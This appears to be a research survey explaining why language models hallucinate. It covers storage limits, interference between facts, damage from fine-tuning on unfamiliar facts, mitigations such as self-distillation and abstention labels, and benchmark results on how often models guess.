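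Researchers reduced hallucination by making models less calibrated. In one experiment, they fine-tuned T5-Small, a small language model, on invented biographies and repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training. The share of false statements in its free writing fell by about 40%, because the model shifted probability towards facts it had learned well. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about level, while an unmodified model's kept slowly improving. But late repetition made two GPT-2 models hallucinate more, and only repetition at the start reduced their hallucination, by 8 to 10%. These models are old and small, so the results are stronger evidence for the link between rare facts and errors than for repetition as a general remedy.

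### How much the weights can store

The once-seen bound assumes that a model remembers whatever it reads. The bound cannot explain why models invent references to journal articles, because most articles appear in several places, such as publication indexes and their authors' websites. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited storage as one possible cause of these invented references.

Researchers measure storage in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A birthday, if all 365 dates are equally likely, contains $\log_2 365$, or about 8.5 bits. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models of many sizes on invented biographies and calculated how many bits each must have stored to answer as accurately as it did. After training on each fact 1,000 times in varied wording, the models stored about two bits per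 weight. At that rate, a birthday takes up just over four weights, not counting the name. A model with seven billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, which by their estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

Capacity therefore looks ample, but models use it poorly for rare facts. When each fact appeared only 100 times in training, storage fell to one bit per weight. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of useless text for every useful one, the models stored about 20 times less useful knowledge, even though each useful fact still appeared 100 times. With 1,000 appearances, they stored only 1.3 times less. Putting a marker in front of the useful text, much like adding a website's name, reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold. More text can therefore reduce how many rare facts a model learns, but labels that help it distinguish good sources from bad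 ones prevent most of that loss.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated a higher capacity, about 3.6 bits per weight, by training models on random data, which contain no patterns to exploit. Memorisation levelled off once the models reached that capacity.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, looked for the same limit in released models, using 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights, accuracy rose with the logarithm of model size, which accounted for 91% of the variation. Newer models were not measurably more accurate on these questions than older models of the same size, even though small models have improved quickly at reasoning. Li dropped any question that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong, which would have strengthened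 the measured link between size and accuracy. This filtering is less likely to explain the lack of improvement over time.

A limit on storage can also make known facts less reliable as a model learns new ones. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, consider a set of questions, each with $K$ equally likely answers. A learner sees the answers to a share $f$ of the questions, and its memory has room for $b$ bits per answer seen. They prove that

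$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; f\,D(b) + (1-f)\,\frac{K-1}{K}$$

The second term covers the answers it never saw, which it can only guess. In the first, $D(b)$ is the lowest possible error rate on the answers it did see. It is zero only if $b$ is at least $\log_2 K$. For 5,000 questions with ten possible answers each and 160 bits of memory, the formula gives these minimum error rates:

| Answers seen | Bits per answer | Error rate on answers seen | Error rate on all questions |
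|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.2 | 1.1% | 89.1% |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65.3% | 87.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 78.7% | 85.5% |

Overall accuracy rises from 10.9% in the first row to 14.5% in the last, but the chance of a correct answer about something in the training data falls from near certainty to 21%. The learner could avoid this drop by storing 48 answers exactly and ignoring the rest, so more data doesn't have to damage what it has already stored.

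Real models seem to spread their memory more thinly than that. Wang and colleagues taught several Qwen and DeepSeek models random pairings of made-up names and digits by training only a small set of added weights. The models made more errors on these pairings as the number of pairings grew, but adding more weights delayed the increase. They began to fail on rephrased questions sooner than on direct ones. However, fine-tuning a small set of added weights may not resemble pretraining a whole model.

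### Interference and overshadowing

A network can hold more facts than it has separate dimensions by storing them in overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. If the vector $\mathbf v_i$ represents fact $i$, reading it back gives

$$r_i = \langle \mathbf v_i, \mathbf v_i\rangle + \sum_{j \ne i} \langle \mathbf v_i, \mathbf v_j\rangle$$

The first term is the fact itself, and the second is interference from all the other facts. Two random directions typically overlap by about 0.1 in 100 dimensions and by about 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. A larger network therefore has less interference, and a fact that appears often in training can leave a stronger signal that stands out from the interference.

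If this account is right, models should confuse related facts rather than make random errors. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports an experiment with small models that had too few dimensions for the facts they were trained on. Between 84% and 89% of their errors were of the predicted kinds. Mostly, the models found the right subject but mixed up its attributes, as if naming the city where someone works when asked where she was born. The right answer was usually among the model's top few choices out of 4,096. Nobody has shown that the same mechanism produces the errors of large commercial models.

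Common facts can also override rarer ones that share most of their wording. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) found such errors even in models trained only on true statements. In an example from their follow-up paper, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea names Kim Jong Un. The country's association with its leader is so strong that the word "singer" has too little influence on the answer.

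A follow-up paper, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), measured how the effect grows. The researchers trained models from scratch on artificial statements in which the common version appeared between two and 100 times as often as the rare one. They then measured how often the models gave the common answer to the rare prompt, relative to how often they gave it to the common prompt. This relative rate rose in proportion to the logarithm of the imbalance, so going from 2:1 to 20:1 adds as much as going from 5:1 to 50:1. Adding text about popular subjects can therefore make a rare fact harder to recall, even if the fact appears as many times as before.

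Overshadowing also increased with model size, despite evidence that larger models recall more facts. Both can be true, because a larger model may store more rare facts overall but favour the common answer more strongly when two facts have almost the same prompt. Zhang and Li's team built their data to contain such pairs, and none of their models had more than 13 billion weights.

Some overshadowed information can be recovered without retraining the model. The team's method hides parts of the prompt to find words that have too little influence on the prediction, then increases that influence. It improved accuracy by 27.9% on the team's own overshadowing test.

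### Predicting which references a model will invent

If interference limits recall, a model's success should depend on its size and on how often a subject appears in its training text. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested this by asking 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated service compared the models' 8,913 references with databases of real publications. The quality score, from 0 to 1, combines how closely a reference matches a real work with how relevant that work is to the topic.

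The main analysis covers 16 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with between one billion and 405 billion weights. The researchers fitted the formula

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $P$ is the number of weights in billions and $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for how often the topic appears in the training text. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The formula explains 60% of the variation in quality. Model size alone accounts for 42.1%, and topic frequency adds 17.8%.

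| Quality given by the formula | 8 billion weights | 405 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change (1.2 million works) | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| School dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works) | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The smallest models mostly filled in a template. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references for political science, and eight of them were Robert Dahl's 1971 book, listed with different publication years. Qwen3 8B cited an author named Smith on all 24 topics. Somewhat larger models often recalled a real paper but got the year, the journal or a co-author wrong. Larger models also recalled less famous papers. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B.

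Closing the remaining gap through size alone would require a much larger model. The largest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights and scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on the second topic would take about 50 trillion weights. The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion, and both estimates extrapolate far beyond the model sizes studied. For topics this rare, the researchers recommend retrieval rather than larger models.

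The study is observational, and its measure of topic frequency reflects both how often a topic appears in the training text and how many separate papers on it there are to remember. Doubling the corpus likewise brought in new names. About 40% of the variation remains unexplained, and models of the same size from different developers sometimes differed widely. One of the researchers co-founded the service that checked the references. The other four compared its results with human reviewers' judgments. The two agreed in 94.4% of cases, and the service never accepted an invented reference as real.

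The instructions asked for ten references and no commentary, so a model that followed them had no way to indicate that it could recall only three. The experiment measures what models can recall when they have to answer, not how often they would invent references if they were allowed to list fewer.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no language model can avoid hallucination entirely. They define hallucination as any difference between a model's output and the correct output of a computable function, and use results from learning theory to show that no model can learn all computable functions. A model used as a general problem solver must therefore be wrong on some inputs, but the proof does not establish how often. A reply, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), accepts the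 theorem and argues that the errors can be made rare enough not to matter in practice.

The once-seen bound gives a rate only for models that match their training text. Kalai and Vempala say that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable. The OpenAI paper describes a simple exception, a program that uses a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates. It is consistent with the theorem because it replies "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in ordinary text, which makes its $\delta$ large.

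A base model, by contrast, produces "I don't know" about as often as the people who wrote its training text did, and that rate has little to do with the gaps in its own knowledge. Post-training can change this. The resulting model would be miscalibrated in the theorem's sense, because its text would no longer resemble the training text, but its confidence could still match its accuracy perfectly. A model can therefore stop making things up without becoming overconfident or underconfident, though the title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* is easy to misread as meaning the opposite.

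Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove under similar assumptions that a model that generates statements outside its training data will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. They also prove that a larger corpus can't prevent this. Their proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for the birthdays of strangers but not for arithmetic, where a model can work out new correct statements.

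A model that has not learned an arbitrary fact can only guess or abstain. A model that always abstains never hallucinates but is useless, and *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) treats the problem as a trade-off between avoiding errors and guaranteeing answers to a large set of questions. In the doubled corpus, a model with perfect memory could answer the 76% of questions whose answers it had read and abstain on the other 24%. If it guessed on those too, its accuracy would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and almost a quarter of all its answers would be wrong. Real models have imperfect memories and cannot always tell which facts they have stored. The OpenAI researchers argue that most tests also encourage guessing because they give no credit for abstaining.

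## Fine-tuning on facts the model does not already know

Developers can try to teach a model facts it didn't learn in pretraining by fine-tuning it on them. A company might do this with its products, prices and policies. The model can learn the new facts if training goes on long enough, but it may also start giving wrong answers to questions it used to get right.

### How unknown facts lower accuracy on known ones

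Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured this side effect in PaLM 2-S, a pretrained Google model. They used 12 kinds of short factual question, such as where a place is or whom someone married. To find out what the model already knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set, they recorded the answer the model gave when it chose the most probable token at each step, and 16 more answers drawn partly at random.

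| Category | Top answers | Random answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Not needed | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Not needed | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

For example, the model placed Benedict, which is in Hubbard County, in Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, so that fact counted as unknown.

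The researchers then built training sets of 6,142 questions with their correct answers and varied the share of unknown facts from zero to 100%. The test questions were about other people and places, so the training sets could not supply their answers. When one fine-tuned model scored lower than another, the main reason was that it failed on facts the original model already knew.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the training set, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown facts from the training set hardly changed the result. After 50 passes, the model had learned every training answer but did worse on the test. With half the training facts unknown, test accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8%. With all of them unknown,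 it fell from 37.5% to 25.8%, and accuracy on highly known facts fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

A linear formula describes the results well, explaining 86% of the variation in accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown facts in it that the model has learned so far. If half the set is unknown, learning that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points, which matches the drop in the experiment. These models always gave an answer, so each point of lost accuracy was also an extra point of wrong answers, and in this sense hallucination rose linearly.

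The damage extended to seven kinds of question that were not in the training sets, but it was smaller there (a coefficient of −3.0 instead of −8.3). For instance, learning the locations of unfamiliar places could make the model worse at naming company founders.

### Confident errors appear together with knowledge

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed the whole process in small models they trained from scratch. The training text consisted of invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and home city in varied wording. The researchers tested each fact in a wording the model had not seen for that person, so memorising sentences would not help.

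The models learned in three stages. They first learned how common each answer was, such as which cities appeared most often as birthplaces, but nothing about individuals. Their performance then stayed flat for a long time. Finally, they gradually learned which facts belonged to which person.

The length of the flat stage was almost proportional to the number of people in the training text. During it, the models developed a way of using a person's name to look up the other facts about that person. This involves attention layers, the parts of the network that carry information from one position in the text to another. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of a model that was already past the flat stage, the new model skipped it.

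Adding more people to the training data can delay the point at which a model learns anything about any of them. Changing the order of the material helps. With 128,000 people, a model trained first on a subset and then on everyone reached 94.9% accuracy. Training only on a fixed group of 83,000 would have given 63.3% across all 128,000.

The models began to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in the training text when they began to learn about individuals who were. If 50 birthplaces are equally common, the best prediction for an unfamiliar person is a probability of 2% for each. In the flat stage the models did roughly this. In the last stage they gave high probabilities to particular wrong answers, and their predictions about unfamiliar people became worse than if they had used only the overall frequencies. They were still less confident about these people than about people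 in the training text, so lower confidence was some indication that an answer might be wrong.

When the models were then fine-tuned on new people, their accuracy on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred training steps, before they had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. The models still retained some of what they knew about the original people, and with longer training they did learn the new facts.

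Fine-tuning on people who appeared only rarely in the training text did not cause such a collapse. Further training on 120,000 of these people raised one model's accuracy on facts about them from about 50% to nearly 70%, without a sudden loss of other knowledge. So fine-tuning can safely add to a model's knowledge when the material is partly familiar. These models had only 44 million weights, excluding those that represent tokens, and were trained only on biographies, so the collapse may happen at a different speed in commercial models.

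### Two explanations

One explanation is that the model learns to answer without grounds. When developers train it to answer a question whose answer it has no way of knowing, they reward it for giving a specific answer anyway, and it may then do the same with other questions. If this is right, the response developers train the model to give to unfamiliar questions should matter most, and the subject of the new facts should matter little.

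The other explanation is that new facts disturb old ones. Both go into the same weights, so a change that stores a new fact can alter the answer to an old question. The damage should then be worst for facts about subjects that the model represents in a similar way, and it should grow with the number of similar facts. (If the model were simply running out of storage, the number of new facts would matter but their similarity would not.)

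*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) gives strong evidence of the habit. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the right answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while those to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. As new questions became less familiar, the model's answers moved towards an even split between B and C, because it had learned that this guess worked best for questions it could not answer.

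They then trained models on trivia with "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar questions. These models answered "I don't know" more often as new questions became less familiar. When the researchers assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels to training questions at random, how often the models answered "I don't know" no longer depended on familiarity.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish between the explanations by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 1.5B on invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had city-like names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million new facts, accuracy on real places the model had known before fine-tuning fell by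 39 points with city-like names, but by no more than 4 with random identifiers.

The researchers also made names of intermediate similarity by replacing one or two pieces of each city-like name with pieces of identifiers. They trained the model on 10,000 facts of each type.

| Names of the invented places | Similarity to real cities inside the model | Accuracy lost on known places |
|---|---|---|
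| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The model had this ordering of similarities before fine-tuning began. Every version trained it to state facts it had no grounds for, so a general habit of answering without grounds should have done similar damage in each. But the habit could be narrower, since a model could learn to guess about strings like Loc_fcfb46ee without learning to guess about cities.

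Changes in the model's internal representations are harder to explain as a habit. Learning the city-like names shifted its representations of real places that were not in the training set by about 11%, while learning the random identifiers shifted them by about 5%.

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of memory. Each fact pairs a vector $k$ for its subject with a vector $u$ for its answer. Learning new fact $j$, whose answer is $a_j$, changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by

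$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar u_j\rangle \,\langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and $\bar u_j$ is the average answer that the model predicted for the new subject. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece makes "Greece" a more likely answer for Milan because the model represents the two names similarly. One such change does no harm, but many can make a wrong answer more likely than the right one. This is more likely to happen when there are more new facts, when they overlap more with the old subject, and when the right answer had a smaller lead at the start.

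The account predicts that the model should lose its weaker knowledge first. In a test on real facts, accuracy after fine-tuning fell by about 13 points on "highly known" facts and about 21 points on "maybe known" facts. The account predicts only the order of such losses, not their size.

The evidence for the two explanations comes from different kinds of questions. Kang and colleagues studied what a model does when it does not know the answer, and a learned habit explains their results well. Kaplan and colleagues studied errors on facts the model had previously known, which disturbance explains better. The same fine-tuning could cause both kinds of error.

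### Which kinds of new fact do the most damage

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, separated the effects of different types of fact and different tasks. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a degree subject and a university, and taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned it on questions about 1,000 of the people it knew and tested it on the other 1,000. In each of four further versions, they replaced all the facts of one type, such as birth years, with facts about people the model had never seen.

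On average, accuracy on the affected type fell from 54% to 25%. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points on the other three types, for which the training data still included examples about familiar people. On real-world questions from Wikidata, accuracy fell from 19.9% to 16.4%.

Harm was greatest when every example of a type was unfamiliar. When the researchers replaced only some of the familiar birth years with unfamiliar ones, accuracy declined slowly at first. When they deleted all the familiar ones, even a few unfamiliar birth years did severe damage. The share of unknown facts in the whole training set can therefore be a poor guide to the risk. A company that adds a few hundred facts of an entirely new type to a large, otherwise familiar training set may still cause errors.

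In these experiments the model made only three passes through the data, but it needed 20 passes to learn most of the unfamiliar facts. The harm therefore came before most of the learning, unlike in the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues. This suggests that stopping training early may not prevent the harm when a whole type of fact is new.

The errors also spread to other tasks, mainly through shared wording. Fine-tuning the model on a reasoning task about unfamiliar people lowered its performance on that task by 25.6%. Performance dropped by 16.6% on tasks that used similar words to ask something different, such as whether a birth year is even instead of odd, but by only 6.7% on tasks that asked the same thing in different words.

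Dang and colleagues link the errors to attention. As the share of unfamiliar facts rose, the model paid less attention to the person's name and relied more on the rest of the question. Adding a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to its original state made the errors on the affected type and on real-world questions much less severe, which suggests the change in attention helps cause them.

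Zucchet and colleagues instead blame the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately and store many of the links between subjects and facts. Attention patterns in their models stayed stable while accuracy collapsed, and they reproduced the collapse in a tiny network with no attention layers. Kaplan and colleagues' results support this explanation, since training only the feed-forward layers did as much damage as training the whole network. The different conclusions can be reconciled, because a change in one feed-forward layer alters what later attention layers receive. It is still unclear how much of the damage comes from losing facts and how much from failing to retrieve them.

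### Familiar facts can make a model overconfident

Leaving unfamiliar facts out of fine-tuning does not solve the calibration problem. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice science questions, varying the share that the model already knew. Calibration was best when it knew none of the training questions, and was already worse when it knew a fifth of them.

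When models were fine-tuned on known questions, accuracy stopped rising after about 200 training steps, but confidence kept growing because training continued to raise the probability of the right answers. With unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. Confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better after training on unknown questions (AUROC 0.85) than on known ones (0.77).

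These results are compatible with the studies of forgetting, which measured accuracy on isolated facts. Learning the answer to a science question may also help with other science questions, unlike learning where Benedict is. Deleting a quarter of the known questions improved calibration on one set of questions and worsened it on another. A penalty on high confidence, applied only to questions the model already knew, was more successful. It reduced expected calibration error by 57% on average for Llama 3 8B, compared with ordinary fine-tuning, without lowering accuracy.

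### Adding new facts with less damage

The simplest precaution is to keep the model from learning unknown facts. In the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, stopping training when accuracy peaked, rather than after 50 passes, left accuracy 4.2 points higher when half the facts were unknown and 11.7 points higher when all of them were. Removing the unknown facts from the training set worked about as well. The researchers add that the developers of Llama 3 matched its fine-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining. Training only on the most familiar facts was not the best choice, however. A model trained only on "highly known" facts reached 40.5% accuracy, compared with 43.6% for one trained only on "maybe known" facts.

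These precautions help a developer who wants to teach a model a task or a style, but not one who needs it to learn new facts, because a model whose training stops early has not learned most of them. That developer could supply the facts through retrieval instead. If the facts have to go into the weights, the developer needs a training method that limits the damage.

More training on the same kind of material can lower accuracy. Dang and colleagues also tested continued pretraining, in which the model predicts plain text that contains the facts. With familiar facts, ten times as much text raised average accuracy from 56% to 72%. When one type of fact was unfamiliar, the same increase in text lowered accuracy on that type from 51% to 9%. They attribute the drop to the larger number of weight updates, since making more updates on the original text had a similar effect.

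**Labelling unknown facts "I don't know"** prevents many wrong answers at some cost in right ones. Gekhman and colleagues tried this with the training set in which half the facts were unknown. Their figures give these shares of all test questions:

| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers, early stop | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" labels, early stop | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
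| Real answers, 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" labels, 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

At the early stopping point, the labels reduced wrong answers by 35 percentage points and right answers by 7. The model got 61.8% of the questions it attempted right both then and after longer training, so the extra training no longer made its answers less reliable. Both explanations predict this, because the labels teach a better habit and also leave the model with no new facts to store. Without new facts, however, the labels cannot teach the model the company's facts.

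The loss can be much greater. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested two Trust-Align models, which had been fine-tuned to abstain, on questions that came with retrieved documents. The smaller one correctly abstained on 89.3% of the questions it should have declined, up from 35.7% before the fine-tuning. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and its accuracy across all the answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. It was right about as often as before on the answerable questions it attempted (52.2% against 50.3%), so it had not become much better at choosing which of them to answer. In *Stick to What You Know* (2026), too, the model that was best at refusing unanswerable questions also refused most often in a general test of factual accuracy.

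**Mixing in familiar facts** helps, but the effect depends on when they appear. Kaplan and colleagues mixed equal numbers of known and unknown facts throughout training, and accuracy on other known facts still fell about 15 points from its peak. Zucchet and colleagues repeated some of the original biographies during fine-tuning, which reduced the final loss but did not prevent the initial collapse.

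Dang and colleagues trained a model on unfamiliar facts first and then on familiar ones, which made up 20% of the total. The model was then almost as accurate on facts it already knew as a model trained only on familiar facts. Training on the same examples in shuffled order worked much less well. Familiar facts helped even when they made up only 5% of the total or were of a different type, so the method does more than remind the model of particular facts.

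Developers can also train a model on partly familiar facts before harder ones. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned Qwen2-7B only on "maybe known" facts. The model then did better on 31% of the "weakly known" facts, which were not in the training set, but on only 3% of the unknown ones. It also did worse on 21% of the facts it had known best, although some of these changes were random variation between tests. In a second round, the researchers trained it on the facts that had become "maybe known" and mixed in 20% of the best-known ones. This increased the amount of knowledge the model gained by 24%. The method mainly strengthens partial knowledge, so it helps less when the facts are entirely new to the model.

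**Training on many rewordings** of a new fact does not seem to protect older facts. Zucchet and colleagues, following Allen-Zhu and Li, regard varied wording as necessary for a model to learn a fact well enough to use it in other sentences, instead of memorising one sentence. But the biographies of new people in their fine-tuning experiments varied in wording, and knowledge of the original people still collapsed.

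**Self-distillation** has the best measured results for a model that must learn new facts and keep old ones. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model on familiar facts for one pass, so that it learned the question format, and saved a frozen copy. They then trained it on familiar and new facts together, with a penalty for giving words different probabilities from those the frozen copy gave them:

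$$\text{loss} = \text{loss on the training answers} + \lambda \times \text{difference from the frozen copy}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A higher value protects old facts better but slows the learning of new ones. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, except in the first row, where the model trained on known facts only:

| Method | Accuracy on other known facts | New facts learned |
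|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | 95.8% | None |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Training a small set of added weights | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Training only the attention layers | 93.1% | 1.0% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

Penalties on changes to the weights worked less well, leaving accuracy on known facts between 80% and 83%. Kaplan and colleagues argue that such penalties apply equally to all changes, while self-distillation limits those that would alter the model's answers. In two larger models, with seven and eight billion weights, self-distillation kept accuracy on known facts at about 95%, compared with 85% to 86% after ordinary fine-tuning.

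Self-distillation also worked on more realistic data, a set of 15,000 instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on known facts by 7.4 points from its peak, while self-distillation lowered it by 1.7. Both fine-tuned models followed instructions about equally well. The test used only 229 factual questions. Ordinary fine-tuning left accuracy just 2.6 points below where it had started, so everyday fine-tuning may do much less damage than experiments in which half the training facts are new.

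## Why models that know more may still guess

Adding facts to a model's weights does not automatically teach it which facts are still missing. Suppose a model has learned the answers to 60 of 100 obscure questions. It could abstain on the other 40, invent an answer to each, or do something in between, and its accuracy would be close to 60% in every case. To abstain at the right times, it has to distinguish answers it remembers from ones it would be making up and act on the difference, and models that know more are not always better at this.

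### A test that lets models abstain

AA-Omniscience measures what models know and how often they guess. Jackson and colleagues published it in November 2025. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative publications and dropped ambiguous ones. The developers tried the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the questions were hard enough, so accuracy on the test is a poor guide to accuracy on everyday questions.

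Each question has a short, exact answer. One asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, while 25 is graded partially correct and 28.0 incorrect. A reply stating that the model isn't certain without checking a source counts as an abstention.

Jackson and colleagues combine right and wrong answers into a net score:

$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

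Each wrong answer cancels out one right answer, so a model that abstained on every question would score 0. Only three of the 36 models tested in 2025 scored above 0, so that model would have placed fourth.

These are some of the 2025 results. The last column is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions the model did not answer correctly.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
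|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered the same number of questions correctly, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude 4.1 Opus was slightly less accurate than either but had the highest net score, 4.8, because it guessed less.

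Among models of known size, larger ones tended to be more accurate, as the research on storage would predict, but they did not reliably hallucinate less. Jackson and colleagues point out that Llama 3.1 405B had a higher net score than versions of Kimi K2, a larger Chinese model, because its hallucination rate was only 51%. General ability did not reliably predict a good net score either. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the company's index of overall capability but had poor net scores because they guessed often.

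These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of size, because the models come from different developers and had different post-training. But they show that a large model can guess more often than a smaller one when it doesn't know the answer.

### Results in late 2026

Artificial Analysis replaced the test in October 2026 with version 1.1, which has 3,000 private questions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The company removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. Net scores fell by two points on average, so the two versions are roughly comparable for most models.

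Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the new version, 79%, and a net score of 67. It therefore answers about 12 questions in 100 incorrectly, which gives it a hallucination rate of about 57% of the questions it doesn't get right. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is second in accuracy and has a hallucination rate of 59%. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model released with it, has a rate of 55%.

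Google's latest models guess much less. The table uses figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) for three of the models. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy is calculated from its net score and hallucination rate. The last column leaves out partially correct answers.

| Model and effort setting | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Share right among answers given |
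|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | 12 | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | 17 | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 5 | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 2 | 96% |

The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, so the 4.2% reported for this model applies only to the medium setting. Because the same model guesses more at high effort, its hallucination rate depends on more than what it learned in training. Longer reasoning may produce more candidate answers that seem good enough to give, but the test does not record why a model answers.

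Google's models used to guess far more. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro's hallucination rate was more than three times Claude 4.5 Haiku's. Better recall alone does not explain the drop since then, because on the older version of the test, Gemini 4 Argon scored five points lower on accuracy than Google's previous large model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

At OpenAI and Anthropic, most of the drop in wrong answers has come from models knowing more. The most accurate models of November 2025 gave 39 to 49 wrong answers per 100 questions, while Claude Fable 5.2 gives about 12. If Claude Fable 5.2 guessed as readily as Grok 4, which had a hallucination rate of 64%, it would still give only about 13.

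A model that knows very little can also have a low hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the current test, at 8%. A small model can get a rate that low by declining to answer almost every question.

### How the hallucination rate can mislead

A model's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't answer correctly, not among all its answers. A model with 60% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 59% would give wrong answers to 59% of the other 40 questions in every 100, or about 24. A model with 30% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 40% would give 30 right answers and 28 wrong ones, so the model with the higher hallucination rate would give more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

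GPT-6.2 Astra does better than this example. It ranks above Claude Opus 5.5 in accuracy, so it must get at least about 65% of questions right, and it can give at most about 21 wrong answers per 100.

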